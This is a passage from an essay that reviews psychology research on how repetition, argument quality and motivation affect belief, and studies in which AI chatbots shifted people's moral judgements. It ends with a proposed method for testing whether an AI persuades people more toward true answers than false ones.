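Someone who uses the same AI assistant for years will encounter some of its claims many times. If they come to accept one, it may be because the arguments for it were good or because the claim had become familiar. People tend to judge a statement as truer when they have encountered it before, which psychologists call the *illusory truth effect*.

Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, were the first to show that repeating a statement can make people more confident that it is true. In three sessions, two weeks apart, they gave participants a list of 60 statements and asked them to rate how confident they were that each was true or false. All of the statements sounded plausible, but few participants would have known which were true. One false statement was that the People's Republic of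 China was founded in 1947 (it was 1949). A true one, quoted in *That's just like, your opinion, man*, was that in Malaysia the wife of a man jailed for drunkenness goes to jail with him. Some statements appeared in every session, and participants grew more confident in these, whether they were true or false, although nobody had given them any reason to.

### Why familiar claims seem true

The usual explanation is *fluency*, the ease with which people take something in. A statement is easier to read the second time, and people mistake this ease for a sign of truth. Repeating part of a statement can be enough. In a 1985 study by Begg and colleagues, people found a claim about the length of the Statue of Liberty's right arm more believable if they had already seen the words "Statue of Liberty". The newer referential theory is that repetition strengthens the links in memory between the ideas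 in a statement, so they seem to fit together better. Both explanations could be right.

Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with more than 31,000 participants. Small studies tended to report larger effects, which suggests that some disappointing results went unpublished. After correcting for this, they estimated that repetition raises truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations. The effect was about as large for false statements as for true ones. It was no smaller when the repetition paraphrased the original statement, which matters for AI systems because they seldom repeat themselves word for word.

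This effect is modest, and for news headlines it was only 0.17. By comparison, Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, found that people rate true news as more accurate than false news by 1.12 standard deviations. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different sets of studies, but people plainly respond to much more than familiarity. The effect of repetition may also depend on contrast. In nearly all the studies, each person judged a mix of repeated and new statements, and the new ones may have looked doubtful beside the repeated ones. Only 5 of the 366 effects that Ye and colleagues collected came from studies that avoided this mix, which is too few to settle the matter.

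How people first encounter a statement seems to matter most. When they had to judge whether it was true the first time they saw it, the later effect of repetition was only 0.10, compared with 0.47 when they only read or heard it. Someone who skims an AI system's answer is more like the second group. Ye and colleagues note that the protection from making this initial judgment seems to wear off after about two days.

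### Whether knowledge protects people

In 2015, Lisa Fazio and colleagues found that repetition made people more likely to accept false statements even when those statements contradicted what they knew. Researchers had long assumed that repetition would fool only people who didn't know the answer. Fazio and her colleagues compared two models of how people judge a statement. In the first, people answer "true" if the statement feels easy to take in, and consult their knowledge only if it doesn't. In the second, they consult their knowledge first, and go by how easy the statement feels only if they find nothing.

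The two models make very different predictions about obvious falsehoods. Let K be the chance that someone retrieves the relevant knowledge and F the chance that ease leads them to answer "true", and suppose that they otherwise guess "true" half the time. The chance that they call a false statement true is then

- ease first: F + (1 − F)(1 − K)/2
- knowledge first: (1 − K)[F + (1 − F)/2].

Suppose repetition raises F from 0.2 to 0.3. If people know nothing about the subject (K = 0), both models predict that false belief will rise by 5 percentage points. If they nearly always know the answer (K = 0.9), the first model predicts a rise of 9.5 points and the second a rise of 0.5 points.

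Fazio and colleagues' data favoured the first model. *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) reported a technical flaw in their version of the second, the knowledge-first model. With the flaw fixed, the two models fitted seven earlier datasets about equally well. A new experiment on 198 people added extremely implausible falsehoods. Repetition had an effect of 0.17 on these, 0.25 on plausible falsehoods and 0.37 on true statements, and the knowledge-first model fitted the results far better.

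In a second, less reassuring experiment, 126 students saw a hint before each statement, and only some of the hints were useful. One useful hint, that helicopters need fuel and gliders don't, came before the claim that a helicopter is an airplane without an engine. Useful hints made students much better at telling true statements from false ones but didn't reduce the effect of repetition. Knowledge seems to protect people best against absurd claims, and an AI system's claims about policy or morals will rarely be absurd.

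### Repeating strong and weak arguments

Trivia statements come without reasons, so these studies can't show whether good reasons outweigh familiarity. *The Impact of Repetition-Induced Familiarity on Agreement With Weak and Strong Arguments* (Moons, Mackie and Garcia-Marques, 2009) tested this by varying repetition, argument quality and motivation together.

In their first experiment, 39 students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, read arguments for a compulsory graduation exam. Half believed their own university might introduce the exam, and the others believed a distant university might. Each student saw either strong or weak arguments, which the researchers had chosen using a pretest. Four of the arguments appeared once, for six seconds each, among others on the same topic. Immediately afterwards, the students rated their agreement with those four arguments and four new ones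 on a scale from 1 to 7.

Students with no stake in the exam rated strong arguments 5.01 on average and weak ones 3.34. They rated repeated arguments 4.57 and new ones 3.78. Six seconds of earlier reading therefore raised ratings by 0.79 points, nearly half the 1.67-point difference between strong and weak arguments. The increase was similar for both kinds of argument. Among students with a stake, repetition raised ratings of strong arguments from 4.32 to 5.17 but left ratings of weak ones roughly unchanged (3.34 to 3.20).

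Moons and colleagues conclude that motivated readers notice the flaws in a weak argument, and that this cancels the benefit of familiarity. But the motivated students weren't better at telling strong arguments from weak ones overall. Their gap between the two was 1.47 points, slightly smaller than the other group's. It was only 0.98 points for new arguments and 1.97 for repeated ones, so perhaps they needed to see an argument twice to notice how strong or weak it was.

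The students rated the arguments, not the exam itself. Someone could become surer that exams had raised test scores elsewhere and still not want one. But if the pattern carries over to opinions, it affects measured argument sensitivity. In the earlier meat-eating example, strong arguments moved opinion by 10 points and weak ones by 3, for a sensitivity of 0.7. If repetition added 5 points to each, the shifts would be 15 and 8. The difference would still be 7 points, but sensitivity would fall to 0.47. A single-conversation experiment could therefore overstate how much opinion change depends on good arguments when people have heard the same case for months.

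### Estimating the two influences

Moons and colleagues' second and third experiments used *process dissociation*, a method from memory research that tries to estimate two influences on the same answer. It assumes that a reader judges an argument's content with probability C, and then accepts it if it is strong and rejects it if it is weak. Otherwise, the reader relies on a feeling such as familiarity, which leads to agreement with probability F. So

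agreement with strong arguments = C + (1 − C)F

agreement with weak arguments = (1 − C)F.

Subtracting the second line from the first gives C. Dividing agreement with weak arguments by 1 − C then gives F.

In the third experiment, 83 students said whether they agreed with each of 60 arguments, waited a minute and went through them all again. Half judged the arguments afresh and half tried to recall their first answers, but the pattern was the same for both groups. An argument counted as strong for a student who had agreed with it the first time and weak for one who hadn't. The averages from the second round give these estimates.

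| | Agreement with strong arguments | Agreement with weak arguments | C | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam at a distant university | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Exam at their own university | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.62 | 0.45 |

Moons and colleagues found that having a stake affected only C. The lower F in the second row doesn't necessarily contradict this, because they calculated F for each student, and the average of many ratios can differ from the ratio of the averages. A bigger problem is that the students' own first answers defined which arguments were strong. C therefore measures how consistently they answered, and a student taken in twice by the same bad argument would raise C. The experiment also had no new arguments to compare with the repeated ones, so we can't tell how much repetition contributed.

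The second experiment avoided both problems, though its strong and weak arguments again came from a pretest. The 52 students read arguments of both kinds and later rated them along with new ones. C was 0.16 for students without a stake and 0.32 for students with one. F was 0.67 for repeated arguments and 0.56 for new ones, so repetition added only 0.11, and most of F must be a general readiness to agree.

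Under the equations, that 0.11 raises agreement by 0.11 × (1 − C), whether the argument is strong or weak. This comes to about 9 percentage points for students without a stake and 7 for students with one, so judging content twice as often barely protected the second group. Under the same equations, repetition can help only strong arguments among motivated readers if it also raises C for them, and the second experiment found no significant sign that it did. The average ratings in that experiment again showed repetition helping only strong arguments among these readers, but the interaction only just reached statistical significance in both experiments. It would be unwise to rely on motivation to make people immune to a bad argument they keep hearing.

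### When repetition makes people think less

Earlier experiments had produced opposite results. In a 1989 study by Cacioppo and Petty, students listened to a taped message about the graduation exam, supposedly to rate its sound quality. Strong arguments were only marginally more persuasive than weak ones after one hearing, but clearly more persuasive after three. Cacioppo and Petty reasoned that repetition gives people more chances to think about a message.

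Garcia-Marques and Mackie (2001), in *The Feeling of Familiarity as a Regulator of Persuasive Processing*, found that repetition removed the advantage of strong arguments over weak ones. Their message opposed government controls on industries that cause acid rain. In their second experiment, some students heard it as background noise while they read about weight-loss centres. All the students then read the message and gave their opinion, which the researchers put on a scale from 0 to 10.

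| | Strong message | Weak message |
|---|---|---|
| Not heard before | 4.51 | 3.57 |
| Heard in the background | 4.47 | 4.45 |

The earlier hearing didn't increase support for the policy among students who read the strong message, but among those who read the weak one it increased support almost as much as good arguments would have. These figures are for opinions about the policy, which Moons and colleagues didn't measure. Each student also read only one version of the message, so contrast with unfamiliar statements can't explain the result.

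In *The Effects of Personal Relevance and Repetition on Persuasive Processing*, Claypool, Mackie and colleagues (2004) suspected that the earlier studies had produced different results because students cared about exams but not about acid rain. They played students the exam message once or three times. They told some students that a faculty committee had recorded it about a change their own university was considering, and others that high school pupils had recorded it for a psychology experiment. In the first group, strong arguments were more persuasive than weak ones only after three hearings. In the second, strong arguments were more persuasive after one hearing but had no clear advantage after three.

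In a second experiment, every student heard a background message, either about the exam or about road taxes, so that distraction and tiredness would be the same for everyone. Repetition again narrowed the gap between strong and weak arguments among students with no stake in the exam, but made no clear difference among students with a stake. Across both experiments, the narrowing among students with no stake was just statistically significant, and the widening among students with a stake was not. Claypool and colleagues had only about 8 to 11 students in each combination of conditions.

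The results for uninvolved people still conflict. Moons and colleagues found that repetition helped strong and weak arguments about equally, while in the two earlier papers it mostly erased the difference between them. Moons and colleagues suggest that a whole message played several times feels more familiar than a single argument shown twice among many others. In all three papers, though, weak arguments gained support among uninvolved people when repeated. Diane Mackie co-wrote all three, so a large replication by another group would be valuable.

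### When familiarity is good evidence

In 2010 the psychologists Rolf Reber and Christian Unkelbach defended the use of fluency in judging truth. If most of the statements people encounter are true, a statement that feels familiar is more likely to be true than one that doesn't. An experimenter who repeats statements regardless of their truth deliberately makes familiarity uninformative, but relying on it may still be sensible outside the experiment.

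Suppose everyone who mentions when the People's Republic of China was founded says either 1949 or 1947, and each speaker has a chance x of being right. A listener is then x/(1 − x) times as likely to hear a given date from a speaker if it is correct as if it is wrong. If x is 0.9, this likelihood ratio is 9. If x is 0.5, the ratio is 1 and familiarity is no evidence. If x is below 0.5, familiarity should count against a claim. Experimenters have reversed the illusory truth effect by teaching people to associate ease of processing with falsehood.

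The defence is weaker for arguments than for facts. People repeat arguments that they find convincing or that suit their side, and a catchy bad argument may spread further than a careful good one. How often someone has heard an argument could then reflect its appeal and indicate little about how well it supports its conclusion.

It also assumes that each hearing adds something new. Suppose each source is right 70 per cent of the time, and a listener starts with no idea of the answer. Hearing a claim once should leave them 70 per cent sure. Hearing it from five people who reached it independently should leave them 98.6 per cent sure, because the likelihood ratio is (0.7/0.3)⁵, or about 69. Hearing it five times from one AI system that always gives the same answer should still leave them only 70 per cent sure, so they will be far too confident if they treat those five hearings as independent.

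People can give repeated claims too much weight even when they come from a trustworthy system. People can discount a source that they know to be unreliable, and in the studies Ye and colleagues reviewed, statements from such sources seemed *less* true when repeated. A system that is right 95 per cent of the time deserves a lot of trust the first time it makes a claim, but listeners need to ignore the repetitions. That is harder, because they can't tell from a feeling of familiarity how many independent sources made the claim. It is uncertain how much they overcount. In Garcia-Marques and Mackie's first experiment, hearing a statement once beforehand had as much effect as hearing it four times, so belief may not keep growing with every conversation.

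An experiment could test whether people mistake repetition for independent support. One group would hear the same claim from five advisers who had each looked into the question separately, and another would hear it five times from one adviser. The first group should end up much more confident. If both groups end up equally confident, people are treating repetitions as if they were separate sources. The researchers could also give some people strong arguments and others weak ones, to see whether strong arguments make repetition matter less.

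The problem grows when many people use the same system. Someone who hears a claim from their assistant may then hear it from a friend and a colleague and take this as confirmation, although both got it from the same assistant. This is the double counting in Qiu and colleagues' model of beliefs, described earlier. If 101 people each had an independent 70 per cent chance of being right, the majority would almost certainly be right. If they all repeated one system that was right 70 per cent of the time, there would be a 30 per cent chance that all of them were wrong. The false claim would then be as familiar as a true one, so its familiarity would not be evidence that public opinion was tracking the truth.

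## Applying the test to moral and political values

Researchers who want to know whether conversations with AI have improved a country's values have no agreed answers to check against. They can look up when the People's Republic of China was founded, but not whether it is wrong to eat meat. Even sorting moral arguments into strong and weak ones tends to assume an answer to the question being argued.

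### Why judging moral arguments goes in a circle

Suppose a man believes that giving up pork has a 90 per cent chance of sparing some pigs from suffering. He values sparing them at 2 and the pleasure of eating pork at 6. By Fishbein and Ajzen's formula, his reason to give up pork is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so he keeps eating it. After months of talking with an AI, he values sparing the pigs at 8. His reason to give up pork is now worth 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, so he stops eating it.

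Suppose an argument changes a man's values and he gives up pork. The argument is poor by his old values and good by his new ones. Researchers who judge arguments by people's old values will count almost any argument that changes those values as bad, while researchers who use the new values will count every argument that succeeds as good. Outside raters could judge the arguments instead, but they would use values of their own.

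Another man might make the same decision without any change in his values. Suppose he always gave the pigs' suffering a value of 8 but thought there was only a 30 per cent chance that giving up pork would spare them any, so his reason to give it up was worth 2.4. Good evidence raises his estimate to 90 per cent and the worth of his reason to 7.2. If a survey's only question is whether eating pork is wrong, it will record the same change in both men, though only the first has had a *value shift*, a change in what he holds to be good, right or important. The circle affects only the first man, because researchers can judge the evidence that persuaded the second without taking a position on how much pigs matter.

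### What there is to track

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. On their view, a value shift tracks the truth if people respond to the quality of moral arguments and the better arguments tend to be on the right side. Experiments can test the first condition, but the second is much harder to check. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong has argued that moral beliefs have a high error rate, so each needs support from other beliefs. A realist might worry about error because people disagree. If 60 per cent of a country thinks abortion is permissible and 40 per cent thinks it isn't, at least 40 per cent are mistaken. Hermann (2017) objects that Sinnott-Armstrong's argument rests on a problematic assumption. If he is right, though, many careful moral arguments start from false premises.

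Other people think values can be judged only by a person's own considered standards, roughly what that person would endorse if they knew the relevant facts, had noticed their contradictions and were under no pressure. On this view, a value shift is truth-tracking if reasons that were bad by those standards would have produced a smaller shift or none. Two people can then move in opposite directions and both be tracking what matters to them. Averages can hide such shifts. If a good argument moves half of a group up by 10 points and the other half down by 10, the average shift is zero, and argument sensitivity is undefined because it divides by that average.

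The person-relative view also faces its own circularity problem, because a long series of conversations could change people's standards. Researchers can partly avoid this by asking about those standards beforehand. They might ask people whether it would matter to their diet if fish could feel pain, and a week later show everyone the same evidence that fish do. People who said it would matter should change their minds about eating fish more than people who said it wouldn't. If both groups change their minds equally, something other than their earlier standards is responsible. A realist can learn from this experiment too, but may add that people who don't care about pain ought to care.

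### Strong and weak arguments about a taboo

In 2012 Paxton, Ungar and Greene ran a moral version of the classic exam experiments. Participants read about a brother and sister, both consenting adults, who have sex. They then read either a strong or a weak argument that this was morally acceptable. The strong argument was more persuasive, but only among people given extra time to think. The elaboration likelihood model would predict this result, which suggests that reasons can affect even a judgement driven by disgust.

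The result has not replicated well. *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2022), which takes its title from the original paper, reports two larger replications with Czech students, who had either no time or two minutes to reflect. In the first, with 347 students, neither argument strength nor time made a difference. In the second, with 717, strong arguments were slightly more persuasive than weak ones, but extra time didn't increase their advantage. The margin of error in the second study is about 0.15 standard deviations for the effect of strength and 0.3 for its interaction with time. A modest interaction could therefore exist, but there is no good evidence for one.

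The 2012 paper also reported that people gave more utilitarian answers to moral dilemmas, favouring the best overall outcome, after working through trick questions that reward reflection. FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists two attempts to reproduce this, and both failed. Reflection may also push people the other way. *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) describes a recent study which found that thinking about their reasons made people more sensitive to moral norms but not to consequences.

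Sibling incest is an unusually hard case because few people doubt that it's wrong. Weak effects here don't rule out larger ones on a question like eating meat, where many people feel torn.

### Being contradicted by your own judgement

People may find it harder to dismiss a conflict between two of their own beliefs than an argument from someone else. *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision* (Horne, Powell and Hummel, 2015) tested this with a principle most people accept: when lives are at stake, you should use "whatever means necessary" to save as many people as possible. Before being asked about the principle, some participants judged a case in which one healthy person's organs could save five dying patients, while a control group judged other cases. Nearly everyone thinks it is wrong to take the organs, which is hard to reconcile with the principle.

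Those who had judged the transplant case agreed with the principle less than the control group did, by 0.79 standard deviations at first and 0.59 about six hours later. Only 67 of the 195 participants came back for the later part, so these figures are imprecise. In a second experiment, some people rated the principle only after the delay, which made it less likely that they were just trying to look consistent. Among them, a randomly chosen person from the control group would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person who had judged the transplant case 67 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no effect.

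Horne and colleagues argue that coherence matters especially in ethics because we have little hope of checking moral beliefs independently. Their result fits the person-relative reading well. Participants discovered that a principle clashed with a judgement they were surer of, and gave up some of the principle. But coherence doesn't determine which belief to give up. A committed utilitarian would say they should have kept the principle and accepted the transplant. Horne and colleagues also acknowledge that some participants may have kept their original belief and only noticed that "whatever means necessary" covers more than they had assumed.

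The experiment also lacked a bad counterexample, one that only sounds like it conflicts with the principle of saving the most lives. Researchers could add a case in which taking the organs would save nobody, so that refusing to take them is consistent with the principle. If people still turned against the principle, the gruesomeness of the case would explain this better than its logic.

### Teaching students about meat

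Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, studied arguments against eating meat in ordinary university classes. They divided 1,332 students in four large philosophy courses in California into two groups. One group read James Rachels's ten-page case for vegetarianism and discussed it for 50 minutes, with the option of watching an advocacy video. The other did the same with an article and a video about giving to charity.

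About a week later, 43 per cent of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 per cent of the charity group. The researchers also obtained campus food receipts for 495 students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share containing meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent in the meat group and stayed at 52 per cent in the charity group. Schwitzgebel had predicted no detectable change in purchases, because philosophy professors report eating meat about as often as other professors do, even though they are much more likely to call it wrong.

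However, students might have been following their teachers, since all the teaching assistants who led the meat discussions were vegetarians and some told their students so. In *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023) therefore used assistants with a variety of diets and showed factory-farm footage to only half the students. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37 to 54 per cent, and the footage made no difference. The change evidently didn't require upsetting footage or an all-vegetarian staff. But the study had no untaught group for this question, so part of the rise may have had another cause. Among students in the courses, the share of larger purchases that contained meat fell from 51 to 42 per cent, while students outside the courses bought as much meat as before.

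These are large effects for one reading and one discussion, but neither study included a bad essay for comparison. Students who read ten pages of poor arguments might have changed just as much, because they would still have spent an hour on the subject and learned that their university took it seriously. The change in behaviour also may not last. Jalil and colleagues ran a similar study of 215 economics students, which the 2023 paper summarises. The share of meals containing meat fell from 58 to 54 per cent after a class on climate and health, then returned to roughly its old level by the end of the year.

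A whole semester of philosophy changes more views, though perhaps not through greater deliberation. *Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition* (Oktar, Lerner and colleagues, 2023) followed 137 Princeton students taking moral philosophy and 62 who weren't. The philosophy students' views on twelve controversies moved a quarter of a point more on a seven-point scale. They also reported relying more on deliberation and less on intuition than before. Only the drop in reliance on intuition was associated with changed views, while the rise in deliberation was associated with greater confidence.

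Oktar and colleagues suggest that arguments changed minds mainly by giving students reason to doubt their intuitions. If so, a good argument against eating meat might work by first making someone less sure that it is fine. But the students chose their own courses, and the measure of intuition relies on their accounts of their own thinking. Those accounts may be wrong, since Cohen's students were poor judges of what had influenced them.

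### When values resist reasons

Caring about an issue usually, but not always, makes people attend to argument quality. Johnson and Eagly's 1989 meta-analysis separated people who cared because an issue affected their prospects, as a graduation exam would, from people who cared because it touched their values. Involved people were more persuaded than others by strong arguments when their prospects were at stake, but were generally harder to persuade when their values were. They may have been defending those values, or they may have started with firmer opinions and more knowledge. Either way, an experiment on exams could greatly overstate how well the same students would respond to arguments about abortion.

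In 2018 Stanley and colleagues had people decide what to do in moral dilemmas, gave them reasons for and against their choice, and then let them decide again. They rarely changed their minds. They may still have considered the reasons, because someone who has already weighed the main considerations shouldn't move much on hearing them again. But the result suggests that one good argument heard after a decision will seldom reverse it.

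Training in ethics protects people from irrelevant influences less than one might expect. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) asked professional philosophers and other people to judge pairs of moral dilemmas in different orders. The order affected the philosophers' judgements about as much as other people's. It also affected which general principles the philosophers later endorsed. The order of two cases is no reason for or against a principle, so to that extent the philosophers could have reached different views with equally good reasons. Experimenters who present several moral arguments in a row should randomise the order, and should be cautious about using a panel of philosophers to set the standard for a good argument.

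Political persuaders have found that it helps to appeal to values the audience already holds, a technique called *moral reframing*. Feinberg and Willer found that conservatives supported environmental protection more after a message about purity and contamination than after the usual one about harm. In later experiments, liberals were more favourable to high military spending when the case for it appealed to fairness. An audience's values can therefore determine whether a message works, even when the policy stays the same.

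On the person-relative view, this is compatible with people responding to reasons, because a good reason has to connect with something the person cares about. If a conservative cares about clean rivers because she finds filth degrading, evidence that a factory is fouling the river is a good reason for her to oppose the factory. A realist will also want to know whether purity really matters morally. On both views, it is a bad sign if purity language persuades people equally well without evidence that the river is dirty.

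Researchers could test whether a moral frame persuades people by appealing to their values or by making them more responsive to evidence if they varied both the frame and the quality of the evidence. Suppose a purity message moves conservatives 8 points with good evidence of pollution and 7 with poor evidence, while a harm message moves them 2 points and 1. Good evidence adds only one point in either frame, so nearly all the advantage of the purity message comes from its appeal to their values. If the purity message instead moved them 8 points with good evidence and 2 with poor evidence, the frame would be making them more responsive to evidence, perhaps by giving them a reason to care about the pollution.

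### Substitutes for an answer key

Moral and political questions lack an answer key, but researchers can borrow a standard from elsewhere. Schwitzgebel and colleagues chose meat as their topic partly because most philosophers who write about it agree that typical North Americans would do better to eat less factory-farmed meat. *DeliberationBench* (2026) uses deliberative polls, which survey members of the public before and after they learn about an issue and discuss it. It randomly assigned people to discuss the polls' proposals with one of several AI models, or to chat about travel, and measured how closely their changes in opinion matched those in the polls. This comparison is useful for identifying a model that shifts opinions in an unusual direction. But philosophers and poll participants can make the same mistakes as everyone else, and a model could produce matching changes by means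 unrelated to reasons.

Three other methods avoid having to name the right moral answer.

One way to test responses to a moral argument is to vary the evidence for its factual premises. For example, one argument for presuming people's consent to organ donation is that it would save lives. Whether it would is a factual question, even if how to weigh those lives against the wishes of people who would have refused is not. Researchers can show one group a careful study of donation rates before and after such a law, and another group a comparison with a neighbouring country that has presumed consent but also has twice as many transplant surgeons. If both groups become equally keen on presumed consent, their new view doesn't depend on the quality of the evidence for it. This method can't help where people agree on all the facts, as they do in the transplant thought experiment.

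Researchers can test whether people follow an argument's reasoning by planting a logical flaw in it. Suppose an AI argues that factory farming causes great suffering for small benefits, and concludes that eating any meat is wrong. The conclusion goes too far, because the argument gives no reason to object to eating a wild deer that died in an accident. If researchers ask for opinions on both kinds of meat, someone who follows the reasoning should move a lot on factory-farmed meat and little on the deer. If a group moves 10 points on the first and 9 on the second, it has probably absorbed a general message that meat is bad. People who disagree about meat can still agree that the step is invalid, although they may be slower to notice it when they like the conclusion. The experiment should therefore also plant an equally bad step in an argument for eating meat.

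After an argument changes people's minds, researchers can withdraw it and see whether the old view returns. Suppose an argument based on a study of pigs moves opinion by 10 points, and participants then learn that the data were made up. If the shift falls to 2 points, 80 per cent of it depended on the study. If it falls only to 9, very little of it did. Researchers also need a second group that hears the argument without the correction and answers at the same time, because opinions may drift back anyway. They should run the same test on a purely factual claim as a benchmark, since people don't always abandon factual beliefs after a correction, including beliefs they got from an AI.

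People can have good reason to keep their new view after the withdrawal. They may have visited a farm in the meantime, or realised while thinking about the argument that they never had a good reason for their old view. Researchers can ask why they now hold the new view and test that reason too. If people offer one reason after another and their opinion doesn't change when each fails, it probably doesn't depend on those reasons.

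### AI conversations about right and wrong

Several experiments published in 2025 and 2026 show that AI can change moral judgements. None of them varied the quality of the arguments, so they can't show how much of the change depended on good reasons.

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people in Hong Kong rate how immoral various acts were, from 1 to 9, before and after five-minute conversations with a chatbot. One act was a manager promoting a relative who performed badly. The chatbot argued for leniency if someone's rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. Ratings that the chatbot tried to lower fell from 7.5 to 7.0 on average and were at 6.8 two weeks later. Ratings that it tried to raise, which came from 26 people, rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on average and were at 4.7 two weeks later. Ratings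 barely changed when the conversation was about something neutral, such as cats and dogs.

The measured shift could reflect regression to the mean. People who happen to give an extreme rating tend to give a more moderate one next time, even if nobody has argued with them, and this chatbot always pushed towards the middle. The neutral conversations are a poor control for this because they combined high and low ratings, whose movements would mostly cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this explanation out. They also infer that participants didn't notice the influence, because they rated the persuasive and neutral chatbots equally likeable and convincing. This inference is weak, since people can find one chatbot convincing about cats while knowing that another is trying to change their mind.

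For a larger project, *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o. One argued from *deontological* principles, which forbid some acts whatever their consequences, and the other argued from utilitarian principles. In the first study, 124 people each talked with one of the two versions about 20 dilemmas that involved causing harm. The theories conflict in ten of the dilemmas, where the harm does more good than bad, but the harm is wrong under both theories in the other ten, where it doesn't.

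The researchers estimated the strength of each inclination by process dissociation, the method Moons and colleagues applied to repeated arguments. The equations are the same, but U replaces C and D replaces F. U is the chance that someone decides by overall outcome, and D is the chance that they reject the harm on principle when they don't decide by outcome. Someone who rejects the harm in nine of the ten dilemmas where the theories agree, and in five of the ten where they conflict, has a U of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and a D of 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83.

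Each system strengthened the inclination it argued for. Right after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in deontological inclination and 0.98 in utilitarian inclination. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. Lyu and colleagues take this as a sign that people had internalised the principles. But participants answered the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered the verdicts they reached with the AI without adopting the theory behind them.

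A second study of 274 Americans looked for effects on topics the AIs hadn't discussed. Participants rated eleven proposed policies, including mandatory vaccination and legal euthanasia. The researchers estimated that the deontological AI lowered people's intention to vote for each of the eleven by strengthening their deontological inclination, while the utilitarian AI had no clear effect of this kind. These estimates assume that the change in inclination caused the change in policy views. The researchers randomised which AI people talked to but not how deontological they became, so other differences between people could explain part of the link between inclination and policy views.

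In the first study, the two systems argued for opposite answers to dilemmas where the theories conflict, and both persuaded people. This is uncomfortable for a realist, because if those dilemmas have right answers, at least one system led people away from them.

People also change their minds after reading a short written reply. Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, gave 130 younger and older adults two dilemmas in which a runaway trolley will kill five people. In one, you can save them by diverting the trolley towards one person, and in the other by pushing a man off a footbridge into its path. ChatGPT then argued against whatever each participant had decided. About 32 per cent reversed their judgement in the first case and 37 per cent in the second. Those who had been less confident or found the decision harder were more likely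 to switch, but general trust in AI made no difference. The study had no comparison group that answered twice without reading a counterargument, so it's unclear how many would have switched anyway.

Research on meat has so far produced less evidence. *Simulating Persuasive Dialogues on Meat Reduction with Generative Agents* (2025) had AI systems play both the persuader and the person being persuaded. The simulated meat-eater who was hardest to persuade became less willing to cut down on meat at first, then more willing after about three rounds. This result may be useful for planning an experiment, but it isn't evidence about people.

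*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) is the study closest to a test of argument quality. The researchers showed 1,269 Americans advice that ChatGPT had written in December 2022 about the footbridge dilemma. The advice was either to push the man or not to, with or without a supporting argument, and the researchers attributed it either to ChatGPT or to a "moral advisor". The table gives the percentage of participants who judged that pushing him was right.

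| | Advised to push | Advised not to push | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with argument | 70 | 27 | 43 |
| ChatGPT, without argument | 77 | 23 | 54 |
| Moral advisor, with argument | 75 | 18 | 57 |
| Moral advisor, without argument | 78 | 19 | 59 |

The advice had a large effect, and adding arguments did not increase it. Averaged over the two sources, the effect was 50 points with arguments and 56.5 without. A rough calculation from the group sizes gives a margin of error of about 9 points on the gap between those figures, so the arguments are unlikely to have added more than about 3 points. Among people who followed the advice, those who had seen an argument found the advice more plausible (4.3 against 3.5 out of 6 for ChatGPT), so they seem to have noticed the argument.

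Krügel and colleagues think people welcome any advice that gets them out of a painful dilemma. Alternatively, the advice may have reminded them of familiar reasons, such as that five lives are more than one, which did not need spelling out. An experiment with a deliberately terrible argument could help decide between these explanations, because people who only wanted a way out should accept that too. Arguments might also matter more in a long conversation with a newer system, since the data are from May 2023 and participants only read a transcript.

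Following moral advice without hearing the reasons can be reasonable. Harman (2019) argues in *Moral Testimony Goes Only So Far* that people can gain moral knowledge from what others tell them. Someone might sensibly defer to a friend whose judgement has proved better than their own. But this defence applies only if the adviser would have given different advice had the other answer been right. When asked the same question in different words, ChatGPT had sometimes recommended pushing the man and sometimes sparing him, and the experimenters randomly chose which recommendation each person saw.

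## Making the same AI argue both sides

When ChatGPT advised people about the footbridge dilemma, most of them followed its advice, whichever side it took. Moral dilemmas have no agreed answers, so the researchers couldn't tell which group it had misled. Researchers can avoid this problem by using factual questions. They can have an AI system argue for the true answer with one randomly chosen group and for the false answer with another, and see which group changes its opinions more.

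If the first group moves T points towards the truth on average and the second moves F points towards the falsehood, then, as before,

truth advantage = T − F.

Suppose an AI can move people 12 points towards the truth or 8 points towards a falsehood. If it tossed a coin to decide which side to take with each person, people would end up 2 points closer to the truth on average, which is half its 4-point truth advantage.

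The experiments on argument sensitivity used arguments that researchers had made strong or weak on purpose. Here the AI makes the best case it can for each side, and the true side may or may not offer it better material. Let q₁ be the quality of its case for the truth, q₂ the quality of its case for the falsehood, and s how far people move for each unit of quality. Let k be how far they move whatever the AI argues, perhaps because it is polite and writes well. Then T = k + sq₁ and F = k + sq₂, so

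truth advantage = s(q₁ − q₂).

The k cancels out, so charm alone can't produce a truth advantage. The advantage is positive only if people respond to quality and the AI makes a better case for the truth, the two links from the dam example. If either link fails, the advantage is zero, and the figure alone doesn't show which one failed. A positive figure also doesn't show whether the case for the falsehood was worse because the AI had less to work with or because it didn't try as hard.

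The audience also has to be the same for both sides. If the AI always argues against what people already think, it will defend the truth only to people who are wrong and falsehoods only to people who are right, and those two groups probably know different things.

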